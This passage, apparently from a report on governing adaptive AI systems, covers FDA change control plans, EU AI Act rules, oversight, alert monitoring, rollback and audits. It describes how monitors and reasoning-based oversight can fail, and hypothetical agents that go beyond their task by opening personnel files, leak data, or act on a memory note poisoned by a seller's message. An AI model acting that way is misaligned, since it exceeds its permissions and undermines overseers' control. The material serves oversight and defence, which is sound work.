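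The purchasing team plausibly meets all three conditions. It has a shared record of the request and the listings, has the goal of buying suitable goggles, and can place orders. It therefore makes sense to explain an order by what the team was trying to do and what it had wrongly recorded.

The earlier cases of connected systems are closer to List's crowd than to a group agent. The hospital's four AI systems come from different vendors and have no common plan, and the two shops' pricing programs have competing goals. Yet no single system's explanation accounts for the missed alarm or the high price, so an investigator still has to describe how the systems affected one another. A group-level explanation can therefore be necessary even when there is no group agent. It is harder to classify a swarm such as the roughly 1,200 agents that investigators studied after an attack on the AI company Hugging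 Face in July 2026.

List also compares AI systems with companies because both can leave a "responsibility gap", meaning harm that nobody can trace to a particular person's action. The law can close this gap by holding a company itself liable, even if no employee is. A court can make a company pay compensation, but List leaves open how anyone could sanction an AI system. The purchasing team has no money of its own and can't reorganise itself. If investigators conclude that the team as a whole was at fault, they should also name the people who divided up its tasks, because those people can add the missing check.

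## Deciding which changes need a new approval

If the invented company tells one of its purchasing agents to compare descriptions with listings, it changes the team that it tested and approved. Someone has to decide whether the new instruction can take effect at once, after a test, or only after a new approval. There are four main arrangements:

- lock the system, so that nobody changes it after approval
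- approve each change separately before it takes effect
- approve a range of changes in advance, together with the tests each one must pass
- permit continual learning and monitor the results

A company can use a different arrangement for each component. The purchasing company could lock the spending limit, approve each edit to the instructions, and accept weekly batches of memories that pass a fixed test. It could let the agent learn freely which search terms find staplers, because a bad search wastes only a few seconds.

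### Locking or adapting

Locking a system keeps test results and explanations valid for longer, and people with the same details get the same result whatever the date. In *Diachronic and Synchronic Variation in the Performance of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) discuss how medical systems that keep learning can affect quality of care, fairness and informed consent. Such a system may treat a patient in June differently from an identical patient in January. If each hospital's copy learns from local patients, two hospitals may also treat identical patients differently on the same day. A doctor can't easily tell a patient how reliable a system is if the last evaluation covered a different version.

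However, locking a model doesn't keep its risks constant. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, argued that regulators should focus less on planning for future changes to an algorithm and more on continuous monitoring. Patients and medical practice change, so even a locked algorithm can become unreliable. The fraud detector that Ozechi never retrained had the same problem outside medicine. This is a good argument for monitoring every system, but it doesn't show that every system should adapt, since a locked model may work well for years if its cases hardly change.

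If reviewers approve each change separately, they can examine the actual new version rather than a prediction of it. This suits rare, large changes, such as a switch to another supplier's model, but works badly for frequent ones. If a lender retrains its model every quarter and each review takes three months, every version goes live just as its successor is ready for review. A slow review can also delay the fix for a known fault.

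Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue for continual learning in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Most operators train such a system, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance drops. Behdin and colleagues accept this for problems that a fixed system can solve completely, such as checkers. But most real environments are too complex for any finite training to cover, and they keep changing because of outside events and the system's own actions. Owners also revise their goals, and new situations arise. Behdin and colleagues argue that if the system still receives a measure of its success after deployment, freezing it wastes that information.

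One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. It learns from users' responses in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours, which led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning how to match drivers with passengers, and it brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft ran extensive experiments before using it everywhere.

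These results do not separate the benefit of continual learning from the benefit of using any customer feedback. A model retrained once on the same feedback might have achieved much of the gain. Cursor releases distinct versions, so Cursor Tab is an adaptive model with very frequent releases, and its developers could test each one.

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that receive feedback, but the quality of that feedback matters too. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds, while an employer may need a year to find out whether a new employee is good at the job, and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. A recruitment tool that learned only from the people it selected could keep rejecting good applicants, and its data would not show this.

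### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for a range of changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its current guidance for devices that use AI.

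Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the three parts of a plan:

1. The *description of modifications* lists specific, limited changes whose results the manufacturer can verify. It states how often they may occur, whether software makes them automatically, and whether they apply to every device or only to some sites or patients.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change. It sets the pass marks in advance and includes checks that other aspects of performance don't get worse. It also covers monitoring after release and the conditions for returning to an earlier version.
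3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, both separately and in combination.

If a change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol exactly, the manufacturer records the change and releases it without another submission. If the change isn't in the plan or fails its tests, the FDA's ordinary rules for device changes apply, and these usually require a new submission. Most changes to the plan itself need one too. The table gives two of the guidance's examples.

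| Device | A plan may cover | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A new kind of prediction |
| Tool for assessing skin lesions | More smartphones, if their cameras meet a minimum standard | Thermal imaging, or a version for patients to use themselves |

All the permitted changes stay within the device's intended use. Within that limit, a plan can cover continual learning. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explicitly included models that software updates automatically, and the 2025 guidance also covers automatic updates. When updates are automatic, nobody reviews each version before release, so the tests in the protocol also have to run automatically.

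A plan may also allow different versions at different hospitals, the variation that worried Hatherley and Sparrow. According to Brown and Szewczyk, labels should state that the device has a plan and, after each update, describe what changed and the evidence supporting it. A doctor would then know which version was in use, but two identical patients could still get different results.

There is little evidence on how well the plans work. In 2024, the FDA reported that most of the submissions with plans that it had reviewed were for machine-learning devices, so manufacturers were already using the scheme. But this does not show how often they updated their devices under a plan, how patients fared afterwards, or whether a protocol has ever stopped a harmful update.

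### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a new *conformity assessment*, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For a recruitment tool, the provider normally carries out this assessment itself. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial only if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

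Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, which explains the rule, also requires the provider to have assessed these changes. A general statement that the model may learn is therefore not enough. Planned updates to an adaptive model should be exempt too, because Article 3(23) covers only unplanned changes.

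This resembles the American plan, but with less outside review, because the FDA examines a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, while the provider of a recruitment tool usually judges its own. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad definition avoids later assessments, but the provider must then show that the system would meet the requirements across everything the definition covers.

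For unplanned changes, the hardest part is deciding what "affects compliance". The Act requires accuracy, and almost any retraining changes it slightly. Schnurr suggests that guidance should focus on significant changes in performance, bias or robustness, and on new functions that create or increase risks. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, similarly counts a modified product as new if, among other conditions, the type of hazard has changed or the risk has increased. By that standard, retraining that made a tool more accurate for everyone would not be a substantial modification, but retraining that raised average accuracy while harming one group could be.

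The Blue Guide also says that manufacturers do not need to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This saves work when a vendor adds a separate component, but it helps less after retraining, which can alter every result.

*Article 96* of the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early October 2026. It has published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and is preparing guidelines on the responsibilities of companies that modify somebody else's system.

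The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Articles 3(23) and 43(4) unchanged. But it postponed the high-risk requirements, so the rule on new assessments has little practical effect on recruitment tools before December 2027 or on medical devices before August 2028. Most systems already in service stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which also gives vendors a reason to delay large improvements.

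### Changes to a recruitment tool

Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants, which the vendor has assessed only for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. The tool's purpose has changed from one use listed in the Act to another, and the new data and video feature may change the risks.

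He then describes four less obvious variants and leaves them open. The table shows how the definition would probably apply.

| Change | Probably not substantial if | Probably substantial if |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | The vendor's assessment covered those jobs | The assessment covered only shop jobs |
| The HR department regularly retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | The vendor planned this and set limits that the new version meets | Accuracy falls markedly for one group |
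| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | The new settings are within the range the vendor assessed | They are outside that range and increase bias |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | The vendor planned the replacement and the new model passes the planned tests | Nobody planned for it, and accuracy changes significantly |

The first variant is uncertain because the Act lists recruitment as a single use, whatever the job. Schnurr wants guidance on how far a purpose can expand within one listed use. But the definition refers to the purpose that the provider assessed, and testing a tool on applications from shelf-stackers provides no evidence of how well it ranks accountants.

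In the third variant, the vendor could argue that it foresaw any change its settings allow. That argument is weak if the vendor tested only cut-offs between 60 and 80 but the software accepts anything from 0 to 100. The vendor could prevent the dispute by restricting the settings to the range it tested.

The fourth variant is a poor fit for the exemption in Article 43(4) because replacing a model is different from letting it learn. A vendor also can't assess a replacement model that doesn't exist yet. It can at most plan the tests that any replacement must pass.

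Who makes the change also matters. A retailer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists the duties that follow, including risk management, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database. A retailer that only wanted to adjust a few settings is unlikely to have prepared for these duties.

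The amended Act requires the original vendor to give such a retailer enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing where relevant. A vendor that breaks these duties can be fined. The duties don't apply if the vendor clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but that exception makes little sense for a recruitment tool, which is high-risk from the start.

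### An example plan

The vendor could settle in advance how to handle the second variant, with a plan for monthly retraining. In this invented example, accuracy is the share of test applications on which the tool and a panel of recruiters agree about whether to shortlist the applicant. The approved baseline is 88% accurate.

The plan allows the vendor to retrain the same model on the last twelve months of applications for shop jobs. New kinds of job, new kinds of data and a different underlying model all need a new approval. Each update must pass these checks:

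| Check | Limit | If the update fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test set | At least 87.5% | Reject it |
| Accuracy on a new set of recent applications | At least 87.5%, and no lower than the current version's | Reject it |
| Accuracy for each age group and sex | No more than 1 point below that group's baseline | Reject it |
| Shortlisting rate of the least selected group, divided by that of the most selected | At least 0.90 (baseline 0.93) | Reject it |
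| Share of test applicants whose result differs from the baseline's | No more than 5% | Have recruiters review the changed results before release |

Suppose the first update raises overall accuracy to 88.4% but lowers accuracy for applicants over 50 from 87% to 85.3%. The update fails the third check, so the vendor keeps the current version in service and examines the new training data. If the only limit had been on overall accuracy, the update would have looked like an improvement.

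The test sets need enough people from each group to distinguish a one-point difference from chance, which can take thousands of cases. A vendor with few applicants over 50 may have to collect more data or set a looser limit, and it should state its choice in the plan.

If the retailer changes what it looks for in applicants, the old and new test sets may call for different answers, and it may be impossible for any update to pass both. The vendor should then set a new baseline, which requires a new approval, rather than drop the old test set.

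### Gradual erosion through small updates

The choice of comparison can matter more than the size of the permitted loss. Suppose the vendor compares each update with the previous version and allows a loss of 0.5 points. Over twelve monthly updates, the lowest permitted scores are:

- compared with the previous version: 88 − 12 × 0.5 = 82%
- compared with the baseline: 88 − 0.5 = 87.5%

Under the first rule, every update passes and the tool loses 6 points in a year. Under the second, an update that scores 87.5% passes, but the next one fails if it scores 87%.

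The vendor might not notice the decline if it looks at one update at a time. With 2,000 new test cases for each update, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.7 points, so a real loss of 0.5 points wouldn't stand out. A loss of 6 points would be obvious only if someone compared the latest version with the first.

Other properties can change gradually while accuracy stays the same. If each monthly update reverses the result for 1% of applicants, up to 12% could have a different result from the baseline's after a year. If half of these changes were corrections and half were new errors, accuracy would still be 88%. The example plan would trigger a review by the time more than 5% of the results had changed. The tool's purpose can also expand gradually if the retailer adds one new kind of job each month.

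Comparing with the baseline works only if the vendor can't replace the baseline whenever it likes. If the vendor made each new version the baseline, it would again be comparing each version with the previous one. A US rule on medical devices prevents a similar problem. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. It can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version separately.

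Schnurr suggests that the European Commission's AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. He notes that this would create extra work for companies. The work would be modest for a vendor that already saves its baseline and test sets, because it could run the same tests on two versions, but much greater for one that had discarded its old model.

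### When only the combination changes

Approved updates to separate systems can also have combined effects. In Schnurr's hospital, a vendor's planned update to its risk scores could make another vendor's alarms less reliable, even though neither system would have undergone a substantial modification on its own.

A similar problem could arise in recruitment. Suppose a retailer uses one vendor's tool to select applications and another's to score interviews. Each vendor's plan allows the selection rate for any group to fall up to a tenth below its baseline. The table gives invented rates for applicants over 50.

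| Stage | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications selected | 50% | 46% | 8% |
| Interviews passed | 40% | 37% | 7.5% |
| Both stages | 20% | 17% | 15% |

Both updates pass, but the combined fall exceeds the limit that each vendor accepted for its own tool.

The Commission's draft guidelines deal with part of this problem. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), they treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This stops companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. But it only helps decide whether the combination is high-risk. It does not settle who must reassess the combination after an update to one part, or which baseline to use if nobody assessed the parts together.

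The retailer is best placed to fill this gap because it is the only party that sees both stages. It could set its own limit on the combined selection rate and test every update against that limit before accepting it.

### Agents that acquire a new purpose

A company that builds an agent to sift CVs has clearly chosen a high-risk purpose and becomes the agent's provider. HR staff with a general assistant, by contrast, might start by asking it to summarise CVs and later ask it to compare candidates systematically. Schnurr notes that it is uncertain when such use becomes a change of purpose. If the threshold is too low, many ordinary users of general assistants would become providers of high-risk systems.

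An agent can go further even if the staff have no such habit. Suppose a manager at the invented company asks an office agent to plan next year's staffing. The agent notices that a supervisor is leaving, opens the personnel files, ranks the remaining employees by attendance and recommends one for promotion. Evaluating employees for promotion is a high-risk use, but nobody deployed the agent for it.

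The Act's definition of intended purpose doesn't handle this case well. Intended purpose depends on what the provider states in instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so an agent's own actions can't change it. Article 25(1)(c) makes a company the provider if it modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, but in the example, the manager only asked for a staffing plan. A general-purpose agent also usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved purpose to compare its behaviour with.

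The European Commission's draft guidelines propose a partial solution. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose would include those uses from the start. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them. This would cover many general-purpose agents, but not one whose provider had clearly ruled out personnel decisions in all its materials. The guidelines also won't be binding, even in their final version.

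Until the law is clearer, the company can write its own approved purpose for the agent, such as "scheduling, purchasing and travel", and require a new approval for anything else. It can enforce part of this by denying the agent access to personnel files, but an agent with access to calendars could still work out who is often absent.

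## Supervising, stopping and rolling back a running system

The invented company prevents one kind of misuse by denying its office agent access to personnel files. It still has to supervise how its agents use the access they have, and its staff need a way to stop an agent and repair the damage when supervision fails.

### Choosing a form of supervision

People can supervise a running system in three main ways:

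- *approval before action*: the agent proposes an order and waits until someone accepts or rejects it
- *watching with power to intervene*: the agent acts on its own while someone follows its activity and can pause it
- *review of samples*: someone examines a selection of completed actions and corrects the system if necessary

Approval offers the most protection but takes the most time. At three minutes each, approving all 400 of the purchasing agent's daily orders would take 20 hours of staff time. If only 20 orders a day cost more than 500 euros, approving just those would take one hour.

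The choice depends mainly on whether the company can reverse a harmful action and how soon the harm becomes permanent. Watching works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the action < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose a seller ships office supplies two hours after a company orders them. If an alert appears within 10 minutes of a bad order, an employee responds within another 30 and cancelling takes 5, the company can stop the order with over an hour to spare. The same process would be too slow to stop a bank transfer that becomes final in ten seconds.

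| | Slow harm | Fast harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Review of samples, for example of stapler orders that the company can return | Watching, with automatic limits on the number of orders per hour |
| Irreversible | Watching, for example when the agent schedules old records for deletion in 30 days | Approval before action, for example before a payment abroad |

Stopping an agent that is leaking data ends the exposure but can't retrieve data that somebody has already copied. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

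A company can often make an action easier to supervise by changing how the action works. It could hold every payment for an hour, or move deleted files to a recycling folder, as ordinary software already does. It should also reconsider how it supervises an agent whenever the agent gains a tool, because one new tool can let an agent that only made recommendations spend money.

### Why reviewers miss errors

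Approval helps only if the reviewer notices bad proposals. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can keep the reviewer from noticing them. An employee choosing laboratory goggles without help might consider whether they fog up, but if the agent has already recommended a pair and given a plausible reason, the employee may check only the price and quantity.

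Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make this problem worse. Users have to pursue a goal while following a long stream of plans and tool calls and approving one step after another. They develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper reports no experiment of its own, so its case depends on earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation.

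Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had an expert system help people with a navigation task and then made the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. People lost less of this understanding when they kept more control over the task, and the researchers attributed the loss mainly to the shift from doing the work to passively receiving information.

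*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined reminders in software that clinicians use during appointments. Clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in an appointment, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats.

There is some evidence that people also lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for finding growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things may have changed at the centres over the same period, and these doctors used AI as an aid rather than supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues' strongest claim, that "oversight degrades the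 overseer", therefore goes further than the evidence, which is much stronger for lapses in attention than for loss of skill.

Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, studied experienced developers who supervise programming agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time, but the finding does not show how many errors they let through.

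### When a reviewer's picture is out of date

Mitchell and colleagues argue that following a plan while an agent carries it out is much harder than judging a search result. They are replying to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Adapting is harder still when the agent changes, because a reviewer may have adapted to a version that no longer exists.

Suppose the purchasing agent has always respected its spending limit but sometimes orders the wrong size. After a few months, its reviewer checks sizes carefully and barely looks at totals. The company then installs a new summariser that omits the spending limit from its summaries of long sessions. The reviewer is as alert as before but may miss overspending because they are still mainly checking sizes.

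The company should tell reviewers about every known change and what the tests found, and ask them to check everything for the next week or two. It can't do this for changes to the agent's memory, which happen 400 times a day. Instead, it can occasionally insert a known error into the orders awaiting approval and see whether the reviewer catches it. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors in March and 30 of 50 in October, supervision has weakened, even if the agent performs as well as before. The planted errors should cover many kinds of mistake, and the software must block any that the reviewer approves.

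Timing the reviews is less informative, because if the average review falls from 40 seconds to 8 while the approval rate stays at 99%, the reviewer may have stopped thinking or the agent may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring of reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge staff performance.

Another remedy is to ask reviewers for their own decision before showing them the agent's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs with 199 people making AI-assisted decisions about meals. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only a recommendation and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may choose one that does less to prevent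 overreliance.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Such practice also prepares staff to do the work themselves when the company stops the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn against using approvals as a measure of success when training a system. A tired reviewer approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, so a system that learns from those approvals may produce more of them.

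### The arithmetic of alerts

When an agent acts too often for people to check everything, an automated monitor can flag suspicious actions for review. Suppose a bank's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- real alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- total: 10,089

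At three minutes each, these alerts take about 504 hours to review, or the full working day of 63 people. Only one alert in 112 is real, even though the monitor classifies 99% of actions correctly, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones. If reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real alerts, the bank stops 72 out of every 100 harmful actions.

Catching more of the harmful actions would add little work, since a monitor that caught 99% of them would raise only nine more alerts. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total to about 1,090 alerts and the work to 54 hours, but a monitor adjusted to raise fewer false alarms usually misses more harmful actions too. Cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security monitoring centres experience burnout, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

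The bank can rank alerts by how likely and how serious the harm is, and review the highest first. For the table, we assume that this ranking puts 70 of the 90 real alerts in the top 1,000. The bank can also decide in advance which actions are riskiest. Suppose 50,000 of the million actions are payments or deletions, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones.

| Alerts reviewed | Number | Harmful actions among them | Hours |
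|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,089 | 90 | 504 |
| A random selection | 1,000 | 9 | 50 |
| The highest-ranked | 1,000 | 70 | 50 |
| Only those about payments and deletions | 571 | 72 | 29 |

Ranking and risk tiers save a lot of work, but only if the bank's idea of risk is right. After the agent changes, the harm may move to actions that nobody reviews, so the bank should also review a random sample of the low-ranked alerts. Ranking leaves 9,089 alerts unreviewed, including 20 real ones. Reviewing a 5% sample of these takes 23 hours and finds one real alert a day on average. This stops almost no harm, but after a month the bank can estimate fairly well how much its ranking misses.

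Sampling works much less well for actions the monitor never flagged. Only 10 of the almost 990,000 unflagged actions each day are harmful, so reviewing 1,000 at random every day would find a harmful one about every 99 days. This kind of sample is better for measuring common errors, such as badly worded letters.

### Automated monitors and their cost

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as "block any order above 500 euros". Ordinary software can enforce it, and the rule keeps working when the agent's model or memory changes. A classifier can look for patterns that are hard to write as rules. A language model can read the whole trace to judge whether the agent's actions fit its task.

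The bank can afford to store its million daily records, which would take up 73 TB a year at 200 kB each. Reading them all is expensive because they contain about 44 billion tokens a day. At invented prices, a small model would read them for $4,400 a day and a stronger one for $132,000. If the small model reads everything and passes the most suspicious 2% to the stronger one, the total is about $7,000 a day. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used a similar two-stage design for its "constitutional classifiers", which look for violations of its rules, and that the extra computation fell from 23% to about 1%.

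Using a small model to select which actions a stronger model reviews saves resources, but the stronger model never reviews the harmful actions that the small one misses. If the small model passes on 95% of harmful actions and the stronger model detects 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%.

Srikumar and Nguyen also suggest recording less, noting that network engineers sometimes log only one data packet in 1,000. That is enough to measure traffic but not to explain a decision. At that rate, the bank would record one of its 100 daily harmful actions about every ten days. It would do better to keep full records of all consequential actions and save money by having the stronger model read fewer of them.

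Some monitors read the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. If the agent writes that it will skip a required check, the monitor can stop it before any harm occurs. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls for this kind of monitoring. But written reasoning may not reflect what drives an agent's actions, and developers reported in 2026 that reading it was becoming a less reliable way to supervise models. A monitor should therefore also check the agent's tool calls and their results, and a payment should never be approved on the basis of written reasoning alone.

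The monitor can change too. If the bank rents the monitor's model, a supplier's update could double the false alarms or make the monitor miss a kind of harm it used to catch. The bank needs a baseline and a fixed set of tests for the monitor as well as for the agent.

Srikumar and Nguyen answer the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that restrictions work against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is needed for the rest. Restrictions do reduce the amount of monitoring needed, since an agent that can't make payments, for example, doesn't need a payment monitor.

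### Stopping and restoring an agent

Suppose an employee discovers that the purchasing agent has been sending orders to a fraudulent seller. The company should respond in this order:

1. *Revoke permissions.* Staff cancel the agent's payment credentials and access to the marketplace. They do this outside the agent, because an agent may ignore or lose an instruction to stop. They also cancel scheduled tasks and any credentials that the agent has passed to other agents.
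2. *Isolate the agent.* Staff block its messages to and from other agents and stop it from writing to shared memory, so that a false note can't spread any further.
3. *Preserve evidence.* Staff copy the logs, memory, waiting tasks and text of current sessions before they restart anything. Shutting the agent down first could erase the session that explains the fault, so pausing it is better where the software allows this.
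4. *Restore a state.* Engineers return the agent to an earlier recorded state, which is called a *rollback*, using the snapshots described earlier.
5. *Retest.* The company runs its fixed tests and adds a case that reproduces the fault. It then returns the agent to service with a low spending limit and closer supervision.

If an agent is making payments every few seconds, the company has to revoke its permissions before copying the logs. Stopping the agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. For example, it may have paid for goods but not yet given a delivery address. Staff therefore need a list of unfinished tasks, and someone has to complete or cancel each one.

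The most recent snapshot may already contain the fault. Suppose a seller's message put a false note into the agent's memory on day 3 and the company noticed on day 17. Last night's snapshot would still contain the note. Restoring the snapshot from day 2 would remove it, but would also discard two weeks of memories from about 5,600 orders, most of them harmless. The company could then add back the later memories that don't depend on the note. This preserves more but takes longer, and a missed copy of the note could bring the fault back.

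A restored agent can also be out of date. It may use a search tool that the marketplace has since replaced, or repeat orders it placed after day 2 because its memory has no record of them. Before restarting it, staff should compare its memory with the company's order records. If the fault lies in a rented model and the supplier has retired the previous version, the company cannot roll back. It then needs a different model that it has already tested, or people who can do the purchasing by hand.

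### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores the agent but leaves the rest of the world as it is.

| What happened | After a rollback | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid a fraudulent seller | The money is still gone | Ask the bank to recover it |
| It emailed a customer's address to the seller | The seller still has it | Inform the customer and the regulator where the law requires it |
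| It told a colleague that the seller was reliable | The colleague still believes it | Send a correction |
| Another agent stored the same recommendation | That agent still follows it | Find and remove the stored copy |

The last row applies only to connected systems that learn. Suppose the purchasing agent told three other agents that the seller was reliable, and each stored this as a lesson. The company rolls back the purchasing agent on Monday. On Tuesday the purchasing agent asks one of the others to suggest a seller, gets the same recommendation and stores it again, so the fault returns even though the rollback worked.

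To prevent this, engineers have to use the message records to find every agent that received the recommendation, then check what each one stored and passed on. They may need to isolate and clean all of these agents before restarting any. If another company owns one of the agents, the engineers can only warn that company. They also can't erase what a seller's agent learned during the fault, such as how much their own company was willing to pay.

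### What regulators expect

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The EU has postponed this article along with the other high-risk requirements.

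Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether they realistically can. Article 14 sets no maximum number of alerts per reviewer and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A bank with 10,089 daily alerts and two reviewers might give those reviewers every power in the article. Their supervision would be hard to call effective, but the article doesn't specify the point at which supervision stops being effective.

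The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, found that firms using AI safely generally define in advance when a person must step in. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the examples create no new requirements.

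The FCA is sceptical of human review as a general solution. It warns that manual review can create false comfort or become a box-ticking exercise (Lewis Silkin, *Building AI The Right Way*, 2026). A firm that relies on people to prevent poor results should consider whether the model or its use needs to change (Mondaq, *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The FCA also recommends that firms negotiate a right to notice of suppliers' model updates and keep back-ups in case a key model fails. Some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). Others had no clear route for raising concerns when risks emerged because they had deployed their tools before deciding who was responsible (National Law Review, *AI in UK Financial Services*, 2026).

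The FCA then issued a joint statement on personal AI agents with the regulators for competition, data protection and communications. The four published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) through the DRCF, the forum in which they cooperate. They welcome such agents but warn of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), businesses should consider how consumers give an agent permission to act, who is responsible when something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right.

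In November, the four regulators followed this with a letter to ministers. They expect firms to meet legal requirements before launch and to assess later changes to a product against them. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that an update can alter the legal position even if the product's purpose stays the same, for example by giving an agent access to new data or reducing human oversight. Removing an approval step to save time can therefore have legal consequences.

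Meta's personal agent, Muse, was an early test of this approach. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Muse could renew car insurance and make purchases when it reached the UK in November, but that Meta had withheld the bank account access available in the American version. Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the competition regulator, which will continue to review how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the data protection regulator. That regulator plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* by its executive director, Malcolm (2026). Until then, it expects firms to be able to demonstrate their compliance on an ongoing basis.

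## Auditing a system that will change after the audit

A firm that has to demonstrate compliance can show regulators an auditor's report. But the report describes the system the auditor examined, which may have changed by the time anyone reads the report. The auditor should therefore state exactly what the opinion covers: a named system state, a date, the test conditions and the other systems that took part.

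### What an audit opinion can claim

Suppose an auditor tests the invented company's purchasing agent and finds that it stayed within its spending limit in all 4,500 runs. The table shows how far this finding generalizes.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| State | State 4b9a, with the supplier's dated model name | The agent's memory after its next order |
| Date | 16 to 20 March | What the supplier provides under that name in April |
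| Conditions | 300 requests for office supplies, 15 runs each, in a frozen marketplace | Laboratory equipment, or sessions long enough to need a summary |
| Partners | Three sellers' agents, in recorded versions | Other sellers, and later versions of these three |

"The agent respects its spending limit" would be a much broader claim, and the tests don't support it.

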